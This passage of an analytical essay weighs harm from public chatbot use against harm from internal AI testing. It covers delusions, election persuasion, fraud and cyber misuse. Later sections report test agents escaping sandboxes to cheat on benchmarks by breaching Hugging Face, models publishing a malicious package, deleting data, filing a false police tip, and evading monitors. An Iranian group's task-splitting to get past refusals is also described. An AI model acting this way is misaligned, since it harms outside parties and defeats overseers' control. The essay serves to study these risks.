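Most of the clinical evidence predates that drop and comes from a period when the models were much worse at handling delusions, so multiplying those old harm rates by today's larger number of users would probably overstate the current harm. However, Transluce tested the models with simulated users rather than patients, and it could test the older models only through developer interfaces, where they may have behaved differently than in the ChatGPT app.

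### Disempowerment in real conversations

Conversations can also harm users who show no sign of illness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and academics, used automated tools to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to believe false things about reality, adopt value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Examples include Claude confirming that someone is the victim of a conspiracy, or writing a message to a partner that the user then sends word for word.

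Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. ChatGPT users have at least 62 billion conversations a year, so the same rate there would mean about 48 million such conversations, though ChatGPT's users and uses differ from those of the product studied. Sharma and colleagues also found that the rate had risen over time and that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, so user ratings would be a poor way for a company to detect this harm.

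The study still measures risk in transcripts. The researchers usually could not see what happened after the conversation, and a person who believes in a conspiracy after talking to Claude may have believed in it before. The study shows what the chatbot contributed better than OpenAI's figures do, because it classifies the model's part in the conversation as well as the user's state, but it cannot provide $r_0$ either.

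### The lawsuits

Several families and former users have sued chatbot companies, and their complaints contain the most detailed public accounts of individual cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle suits brought by families, including the family of a 14-year-old who had died. Those cases ended without a verdict on whether the chatbots were to blame.

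On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits against OpenAI. One alleges that a 15-year-old with no history of mental health problems killed himself after ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. The other two allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused psychosis in users who are now recovering. The lawyers expect all three to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

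These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of the injuries. If the claim about the 15-year-old were proved, it would be evidence that a chatbot can start a problem in someone who was previously well, which the Vanderbilt raters rarely saw. The number of suits is a poor measure of the number of people harmed, because most people who are harmed never sue and lawyers choose cases they think they can win.

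### How much harm can be attributed to chatbots?

Suicide is common enough that even a small effect on its rate would mean many deaths. The WHO counted 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, about 9 per 100,000 people. At that rate, around 73,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year for reasons unconnected to it. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the rate by 1 per cent, it would cause or prevent about 730 deaths a year.

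Very large effects on suicide look unlikely. The United States had about 49,000 suicides a year in 2022, 2023 and 2024, while ChatGPT went from nothing to one of the most used products in the country. If half of Americans had used chatbots and this had raised their suicide rate by 10 per cent, nearly 2,500 more people would have died each year. That increase should be visible unless something else was pushing the rate down. An effect of a few per cent in either direction could easily go unnoticed in the data. So a reasonable range for ChatGPT's net effect on suicides is from a few thousand fewer deaths a year to a few thousand more.

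The records suggest that chatbots may be worsening psychosis and other severe illness in thousands of people in treatment in the United States each year, and causing far fewer new illnesses. The rough extrapolation above gives about 2,000 to 15,000 recorded patients a year. The true figure could be much higher because some cases go unrecorded, or lower because some patients would have deteriorated anyway. Chatbots could be affecting loneliness in millions of people, but the average effect is small and the evidence for it comes mainly from one two-week trial.

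These ranges support the claim that public use causes widespread psychological harm, but they don't show that the harm exceeds the benefit. The figures of 560,000 and 1.2 million can't be used to estimate either the harm or the benefit.

Longer trials with a few thousand participants could narrow the range for loneliness and dependence fairly cheaply. Effects on suicide are much harder to measure. A trial would need about 18 million people in each group for a year to detect a 10 per cent difference in suicide rates, and about 1.8 billion in each to detect a 1 per cent difference, which is more than the total number of ChatGPT users.

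Only AI companies can run the largest comparisons. When OpenAI updates its default model, it could give the new version to a random half of its users and compare the two groups. That would show whether the update reduced harm, but not how users would fare without any chatbot. Linking accounts to medical or death records would also require consent or legal permission that OpenAI may not be able to get. On a smaller scale, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) plan to work with Stanford to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Dated logs could show whether a patient's delusions appeared before or after the chatbot started agreeing with them.

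## Persuasion and misuse at public scale

Persuasion and misuse can harm people who never use a chatbot, such as the losing side in an election or the victims of a scam, whereas a chatbot that feeds delusions harms its own user. The risk from persuasion grows with the number of people who talk to a model, while the risk from misuse grows with the number who want to do harm and with how much the model adds to what they could already do. A hundred million new honest users could therefore matter in a close election while adding almost nothing to fraud.

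### Reach and effect

To persuade a voter, a campaign has to get a message in front of them, and the voter then has to accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that most AI experiments measure only the second step, because the researchers pay people to sit down and talk to the model. Their framework treats the two steps separately. If a campaign offers a conversation to $R$ people, a share $a$ of them accepts, and each conversation raises the probability of support by $d$, the expected number of votes gained is

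$$V = R \times a \times d$$

Most of the research is about $d$. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average setup moved people 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and prompt would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed.

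In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested persuasion about candidates instead of issues. About 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. David Rand, a co-author, told Scientific American that the shift was "on the order of a couple of percentage points", which he called modest but substantially more than video ads usually achieve. Among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the models moved opposition voters by around ten points.

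Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with what campaigns already use. In two experiments with 10,417 people, conversations with Claude models had about the same effect as a video of a human advocate or real campaign ads. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against stronger human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. That advantage disappeared when the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a person, so it probably comes from the number of claims a model can make in one conversation.

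| Experiments | Shift right after the conversation | What remained later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points on average | 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | About 2 points in the US, about 10 among opposition voters in Canada and Poland | Many participants still felt persuaded after a month |
| Chen and colleagues, 2025, first experiment | About 13 points | About 5 points after five weeks |
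| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

The points in this table measure two different things. Chen and colleagues' 13 points are an increase in the share of people who support a policy. The two Hackenburg studies report average movement on an agreement scale, where someone can move ten points, from 20 to 30, and may still vote the same way. Only Chen and colleagues' figures can be used directly as $d$ in the formula.

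All these effects are also likely to be smaller outside an experiment. Participants in the 2025 UK experiments talked politics with a model for nine minutes on average, which few people do unpaid. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not apply in real political settings.

How much a model persuades people depends more on whether it is public than on how capable it is. In the 2025 UK experiments, training with ten times as much computing power made models about 1.6 points more persuasive, and the best setup was only 1.7 times as persuasive as the average one. With extra training for persuasion, a small open model that can run on a laptop matched or beat a much larger version of GPT-4o. One deployment can reach thousands of times as many people as another. An unreleased model might argue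 somewhat better than a public one, but it has almost no voters to talk to. The main exception is persuasion aimed at a few powerful people. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the staff who audit an AI system as a possible target, and an internal model can reach them easily.

### From an advertisement to votes

Chen and colleagues tested reach with real advertisements. In one trial on Meta's platforms, they offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about politics. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9 per cent. If the same ad reached 130 million American adults, about half of the total, the expected result would be

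$$130{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{73}{8{,}253} \approx 1.15 \text{ million conversations}$$

$$1.15 \text{ million} \times 0.05 \approx 57{,}000 \text{ votes}$$

In the first experiment, an effect of 0.05 remained after five weeks. Scaling up the trial's spending in proportion would bring the cost to about $4.2 million, which is little for a national campaign, though ad prices would probably rise at that volume.

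In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by about 43,000 votes combined, so 57,000 votes in the right places could decide a presidential election. But those three states have about 7 per cent of the US population, so a campaign that gained 57,000 votes spread evenly across the country would gain only about 4,000 there.

The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a chat works as well on someone who clicks an ad as on a paid participant. The same assumption affects the paper's best-known result, that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per vote compared with $100 for conventional ads. Chen and colleagues assumed that chats keep 100 per cent of their experimental effect in real life and that ads keep only 1 per cent, the lowest answer from the 12 experts they asked about ads. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would put the cost of ads at about $7 per vote.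 If chats also kept only 14 per cent of their effect, they would cost roughly $340 to $530 per vote. The experiments therefore don't establish that chatbots are a cheaper way to win votes, and Chen and colleagues concluded in 2025 that chatbots posed no substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods.

The bigger concern is a chatbot that people already use, because it needs no advertising. Suppose 20 million people (an invented figure) ask a chatbot about an election before they vote. The chatbot could shift 57,000 votes by changing each person's probability of voting one way by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. That is much less than the shifts in the experiments, although a chatbot answering a question isn't trying to persuade anyone.

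### When opposing effects cancel

Equal persuasion in opposite directions cancels out in the vote count. If two campaigns each reach ten million people and each gains two points, the margin between them stays the same, even if they changed many minds. Public access makes this more likely because both sides can buy the same tools.

The two sides' gains rarely cancel exactly, though. If one side gains three points and the other two, the difference is 100,000 votes. The models may also argue better for some positions than for others. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the Nature and Science experiments, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warned that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models know and spread inaccuracies unevenly, even when researchers tell the models to be truthful.

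Two rival AI persuasion campaigns could have no effect on an election result but still leave voters on both sides with more false beliefs. In the 2025 UK experiments, an AI fact-checker rated 19 per cent of the models' claims as mostly inaccurate, and about 30 per cent in the most persuasive setups.

A single popular model with a political lean is a different case, because its errors all point the same way. Suppose a conversation shifts each of the 20 million users' votes by one percentage point. If the direction is random for each person, the expected net effect is typically

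$$\sqrt{20{,}000{,}000} \times 0.01 \approx 45 \text{ votes}$$

but if it is the same for everyone, it is 200,000 votes. Twice as many users would double the second number and raise the first by only about 40 per cent. A lean could come from the training data, from a developer's choices in later training, or from an instruction that the company adds without telling users. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that, even if all campaigns had equal access to AI, its suppliers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

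The influence of a shared political lean has some limits. In a survey experiment reported in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Americans discussed a mistaken economic belief with ChatGPT, which was less persuasive with those who had been led to see it as politically biased. People can also switch to a competitor's model, and researchers can test for a strong lean by asking a model the same political questions thousands of times. A lean that moves voters by 0.3 points could be much harder to find, because it might consist of small differences in which facts the model mentions first.

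### The 2026 midterms

The evidence from the November 2026 US midterm elections mostly concerns how people used AI and how accurate it was. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) covered voters who used chatbots to research their ballots and even choose candidates. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) covered campaigns' experiments with AI texting, mostly to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them.

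McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were using AI for election information, and that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. Even without any persuasion, a wrong deadline or polling place can prevent someone from voting. The number of voters misled depends on reach as well as accuracy, so a widely used chatbot that is seldom wrong can mislead more people than a little-used one that is often wrong.

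Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many votes chatbots changed in the midterms. It would be hard to produce one by surveying voters and comparing those who used chatbots with those who didn't, because the two groups probably differ in age, education and interest in politics. A better design would give a random group of voters a reason to consult a chatbot, then compare their votes with those of voters who weren't given one.

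The evidence on covert political campaigns is better, and it again suggests that reach is the main constraint. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used Claude, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One network, traced by Anthropic to a French advertising agency, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on roughly 70 fake news sites, and most of those Anthropic identified got little visible response from real readers. The operations that reached the largest real audiences distributed their material through state media, including an FM radio station in the Central African Republic.

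AI has made content cheap to produce, but it hasn't provided an audience. This may be partly because Anthropic stopped some influence operations before they had time to build one. Some operators have instead tried to reach an existing audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, for example, describes accounts that invented personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

### Misuse depends on the extra ability

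Fraud, abuse and hacking existed before chatbots, so only the increase counts as attributable harm. If $M$ malicious people have access to a model, and each does harm $h_1$ on average with it and would have done $h_0$ without it, then

$$H = M \times (h_1 - h_0)$$

In this formula, the total number of users matters only if a larger total includes more malicious users, and a determined criminal has good reason to sign up long before the last 100 million ordinary users. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of $M$, because one criminal can run hundreds of them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of people behind them and the number of accounts it missed are unknown.

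Anthropic uncovered a dating app scheme that shows how much harm one operator can do. A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as their users' matches, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.4 million messages, and users paid to keep chatting. Some users told the personas about serious illness or distress, and the personas stayed in character.

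The studio also employed real people, about one for every three AI personas, so it could have deceived some of these victims without AI. Anthropic gave no figure for the money lost. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also describes romance scams, so this kind of fraud is not limited to one company's products.

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, produced far more cases in much less time. Musk drew attention to its image editing on 31 December 2025 by posting a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many as in the previous nine, as users asked it to undress women and children in photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 1.8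 million of them were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a broader definition that included men and children and estimated about 3 million sexualised images. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives that figure a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. LexisNexis noted that the Center did not say how many of the images lacked the consent of the people shown, so 3 million is not a count of victims. Even the lower estimate is far more than the 43,000 sexual videos that one of the largest deepfake forums hosted at its peak in 2023.

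Grok's case complicates the claim that ordinary users add little to misuse. Tools for making such images already existed, so $h_1 - h_0$ may have been small for someone who was already using them. But Grok made abuse easy, free and public for anyone with an X account, and many people who would never have looked for a specialist tool joined in. A product can raise $M$, and harm then grows with the number of people who have access.

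In cyberattacks, AI has mostly changed how much one person can do. Anthropic described a single operator who gained access to at least 14 of 42 target organisations, took data including political party members' records, and published a service for looking up people linked to a political movement. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters stole more than a terabyte from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. According to Anthropic, campaigns like these would have needed teams of skilled operators a year earlier.

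Anthropic's account gives two reasons not to attribute all of this damage to AI. None of the attacks used a technique that was new to defenders, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious ones. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and novel, so they show what can happen but not how common it is.

### Many small crimes and one large attack

The harm from scams and abusive images grows with the number of offenders, since each new one brings new victims. For a rare, very large attack, the number of offenders matters less than whether any of them is able to carry it out. In the saturating probability from the discussion of exposure, a larger $M$ raises the chance that somebody succeeds, but that chance stays near zero for any number of users if the model lacks the necessary skill.

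Many small frauds and one rare, very damaging attack can do equal expected harm. Suppose a dating-app fraud costs 25,000 victims $100 each (an invented figure), and 100 such frauds run every year. The yearly loss is $250 million. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which hackers carried out without modern AI, did about $10 billion of damage. If public access to AI raised the yearly chance of another such attack by 2.5 percentage points, the added expected harm would also be $250 million a year.

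Several recorded cases fall between these extremes. A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software supplier and reached the data of roughly 200 of the supplier's customers, and another attack of the same kind affected thousands of organisations. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with Mali's intelligence service, used the model to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, which exposed nearly everyone in Mali with a phone. Anthropic banned the account, but the ban did not affect the system because it runs on local models.

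Biological weapons are the clearest example of a catastrophe that could start with a public model. Anthropic reported five cases of scientists using Claude for research with potential military uses, but did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. One researcher was planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked high-risk biology on its stronger models, so the researcher used only the weakest ones, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In another case, requests from users with similar aims went to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. These cases are evidence that capable people want this kind of help, but they do not show that a public model has brought anyone close to a weapon.

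### How far monitoring helps

People who worry more about internal deployment can reply that public products already have filters, account bans and outside scrutiny. There is good evidence that these reduce harm. Anthropic found no misuse of Claude Fable or its Mythos models, the strongest it had, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian group that was building tools to spy on people in Iran. Outsiders noticed the Grok images within days because Grok posted them in public.

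The same cases show that the protection is incomplete. The Iranian group got further by splitting its work into harmless-looking tasks. After Anthropic shut down a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude, the platform's operator returned within days. X first restricted Grok's image tool on 8 January, after most of the images had appeared. The stricter rules that followed did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Fable and Mythos hardly appear in Anthropic's misuse cases, which could mean that their safeguards work or that criminals can get what they need from weaker models.

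Safeguards at one company also achieve less if criminals can use another company's model. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI noted that malicious users may use different models at different stages of an operation. If someone who is refused switches to a model that is nearly as good, the refusal prevents only the harm that required the better model. The benefit of withholding a company's strongest model likewise depends on what else is available.

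Monitoring works better against misuse than against persuasion. A company can look for accounts that behave like a fraud ring or a hacking group and ban them. But when millions of people ask a popular chatbot ordinary questions about an election and get slightly slanted answers, there is no account to ban because none of the users has done anything wrong.

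## Harm already caused by internal testing and use

The third premise of the argument from scale is that most realized harm comes from public use. Before the summer of 2026, there was little public evidence that internal deployment had harmed anyone outside the developer. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that models under test broke into real companies' systems and filed false information with public bodies, so the premise can now be checked against cases.

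### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to turn a real software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, and a research model of similar size, which did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work in teams, and had no plans to release it. Both models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to cut them off from the internet. To measure the most they could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking work in its products.

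OpenAI's tests include 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model has ever solved, and some of the 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for a way out of the test environment, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed with one another came from those 198. Once online, they guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, summarised the motive as cheating on a test.

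Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to one of its computing clusters. They took keys to its cloud accounts, code and internal messaging, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied some private data and posted part of it publicly on the site. They also altered one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

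The agents also used an outsider's account on a storage platform that OpenAI has not named, and an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. OpenAI found no impact on its own customers' data or products. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face seems to have published an estimate of the cost.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, said it did not know which model was responsible, and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside its own research systems, which the agents were attacking separately. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised some of them as stolen. OpenAI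 disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings. In May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal software server and that their activity had crashed it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

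After the breach, OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, and on 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It has since restricted its research systems' external connections and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing. It says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also worked with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour.

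### Would public guardrails have stopped it?

OpenAI also checked whether the protections in its public products would have helped. The filters that screen customers' requests would have flagged the models' high-risk work on the test as unsafe. OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product Codex, and found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall by more than 99 per cent. An automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to Codex customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined.

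This is good evidence that each exposure can be far more likely to cause harm inside a company than outside it. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case because the same model was both available to customers and under test, and the main difference between the two settings was the protection around it.

If customers and researchers gave their models the same kinds of task, a hundredfold difference in probability would roughly offset the 134-fold gap in hours of model activity estimated earlier. But very few customers give agents long hacking exercises that may have no answer, so a break-in like this is probably even less likely in an average hour of public use. For the same reason, the result is weak evidence about the risk when an OpenAI employee uses an agent to fix a spreadsheet.

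OpenAI has to turn some filters off, because the test is meant to measure what a model could do without them. But it could have kept live monitoring and clear instructions about which systems are off limits, since neither stops a model from showing how well it can hack.

### Anthropic's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July Anthropic reported three break-ins, and in September it reported a fourth. According to Anthropic, all four happened in hacking tests that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because the partner's test environment was misconfigured.

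In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task.

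Anthropic first said the models had believed they were in a simulation, which made the incidents look like operational mistakes, but it later withdrew that explanation. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic replayed the scenario with clearer signs that real people could be hurt, the model usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

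The three incidents from July came from six test runs, which Anthropic found among about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access, or about one run in 23,500. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, saw a much higher rate in its hacking tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and its count may include milder cases than the four break-ins. Since AISI is an outside tester, its runs also belong under limited release.

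### The October review and the false police tip

Anthropic then looked for less serious cases, which *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts into four groups: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

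In the best-known case, an AI model sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller public models, invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but not to submit forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator.

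The police website had marked the message as spam, so no investigator received it. The department learned about the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The department called the delay "unacceptable". The spam filter is the only reason the tip did little damage. A more convincing one could have wasted detectives' time or directed suspicion at an innocent person.

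Another Anthropic model submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, 19 of them in August. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the department processed none of them and that the model compromised no government systems.

Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It described most of the cases as "persistence", in which a model that can't finish a task works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The ExploitGym agents did the same with much greater skill. Persistence also makes agents useful, which may partly explain why companies find it hard to train away the harmful kind.

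### Tens of thousands of incidents

In September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic. These included attempts to escape test environments, hijack websites and avoid monitoring. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who expected the total to grow.

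This figure is a poor measure of harm. Most of the incidents were not known to have hurt anyone, and the count includes failed attempts. It also mixes internal tests with real-world use, so nobody can tell how many incidents came from internal deployment. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where it could not complete the task without escaping. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would record 15,000 attempts, even if none affected anyone outside.

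The number of recorded incidents would also rise if a company tested more carefully. A developer that ran no adversarial tests would record few incidents, even though its model would be more dangerous.

A few of the incidents Mills describes did affect outsiders. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the Hugging Face breach the most severe incident the company had seen, so the unpublished incidents OpenAI knew about then were presumably less serious.

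### Comparing the damage

The table sets three test incidents beside three cases of public misuse described earlier.

| Case | Who was using the model | Known reach | Known damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, in a test | One company seriously, two other parties slightly | Stolen credentials, private code and some private data |
| Malicious software package | Anthropic, in a test | 15 systems and a security company | Unauthorised access to a database |
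| False police tip | Anthropic, in a test | One police department | Almost none |
| Fake dating apps | A studio using Claude | At least 25,000 people | Deception, and payments of unknown size |
| ShinyHunters theft | Suspected criminals using Claude | A technology provider and many cardholders | More than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records |
| Grok's edited images | Users of X | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women | Sexual humiliation, in an unknown share of cases without consent |

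Public use has affected far more people than internal testing and use, but the severity of individual cases is closer. The Hugging Face breach was a serious data theft, but companies suffer larger ones every year, and the ShinyHunters theft exposed more personal data. The most serious allegations also involve public use, including the deaths in the lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI. No published account links a test model to a death or an injury.

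The gap between harm from public and internal deployment narrows somewhat if we count only the harm attributable to AI, because some victims of AI-assisted crime would have been harmed anyway. The security company Sophos (2026) investigated an attacker who used AI agents to do weeks of work on hacking tools in days, and later used the results to deploy ransomware and steal data. Sophos notes that the methods were not new. Without AI, the attacker might have done the same damage a few weeks later.

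By contrast, nearly all the harm at Hugging Face is attributable to OpenAI's test, because nobody else was trying to steal the answers to it that weekend. Public harm therefore needs to be discounted for what would have happened anyway, but the discount would have to be very large to make public harm the smaller of the two. Even if 99% of the sexualised Grok images would have existed without Grok, the other 1% would be 18,000 images.

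A critic could attribute part of the harm from testing to public deployment, because companies run some tests to decide whether a model is safe to release. That would support the third premise, but the argument is weak for the Hugging Face breach, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for the public.

### Harm that nobody reports

Researchers can find harm from public use in hospital records, court filings, user surveys and social media posts. Harm from internal use usually becomes known only if the company discloses it or an outside victim notices it and traces it back, and both of these routes have failed repeatedly.

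Hugging Face noticed the attack but could not identify the attacker, and OpenAI made the connection through an unrelated alert. Anthropic found its January break-in only in August. It had first searched a set of transcripts that left out the relevant ones, and found the gap while gathering material for METR. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that a machine had written it. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, in one of the milder cases, the operator of a link-shortening service contacted Anthropic.

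Companies had also monitored some of their riskiest work only lightly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, Anthropic had automatically reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on staff using coding agents, not on research and testing.

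Better monitoring may not catch everything. Anthropic ran a newer monitor, which reads models' reasoning, on the transcripts of its three July incidents. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

The strongest evidence against a large amount of undiscovered harm comes from Anthropic's wider search. After finding the fourth break-in, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It covered only one company, so it may not represent the industry, and Claude was checking transcripts of other Claude models. But a search that large would probably have found several more break-ins if they were common.

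The October review is less reassuring. As Rijo points out, Anthropic did not publish the number of incidents, how many transcripts it had reviewed, or the share of runs in which models misbehaved, so outsiders can't tell whether the published cases are nearly all of the incidents or a small selection. The review was also unfinished in October, when Anthropic was still scanning its staff's use of Claude.

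Under-reporting probably affects small harms more than large ones. A false form submission can sit in a spam folder for months, but thousands of them would add little to the total harm. A breach that takes over a company's servers tends to attract attention, as it did at Hugging Face within days. Quiet data theft is the exception, because the victim may never learn of it.

Harms that stay inside a company are even harder to see. An employee who secretly used an unfiltered model for fraud, or an agent that damaged the training of the next model, might leave no outside victim to complain. The disclosures so far contain almost nothing about either kind of harm. Public harm also goes unrecorded, for example when clinicians never ask patients about their chatbot use.

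### How far the premise holds

Most realized harm seems to come from public use. Internal use is known to have badly damaged one company, while public use has affected millions of people. Plausible under-reporting could not close that gap unless internal use has caused serious harm of a kind that nobody outside has noticed. The conclusion would be even safer if testing did not count as internal deployment, because nearly all the known internal cases happened in tests or training.

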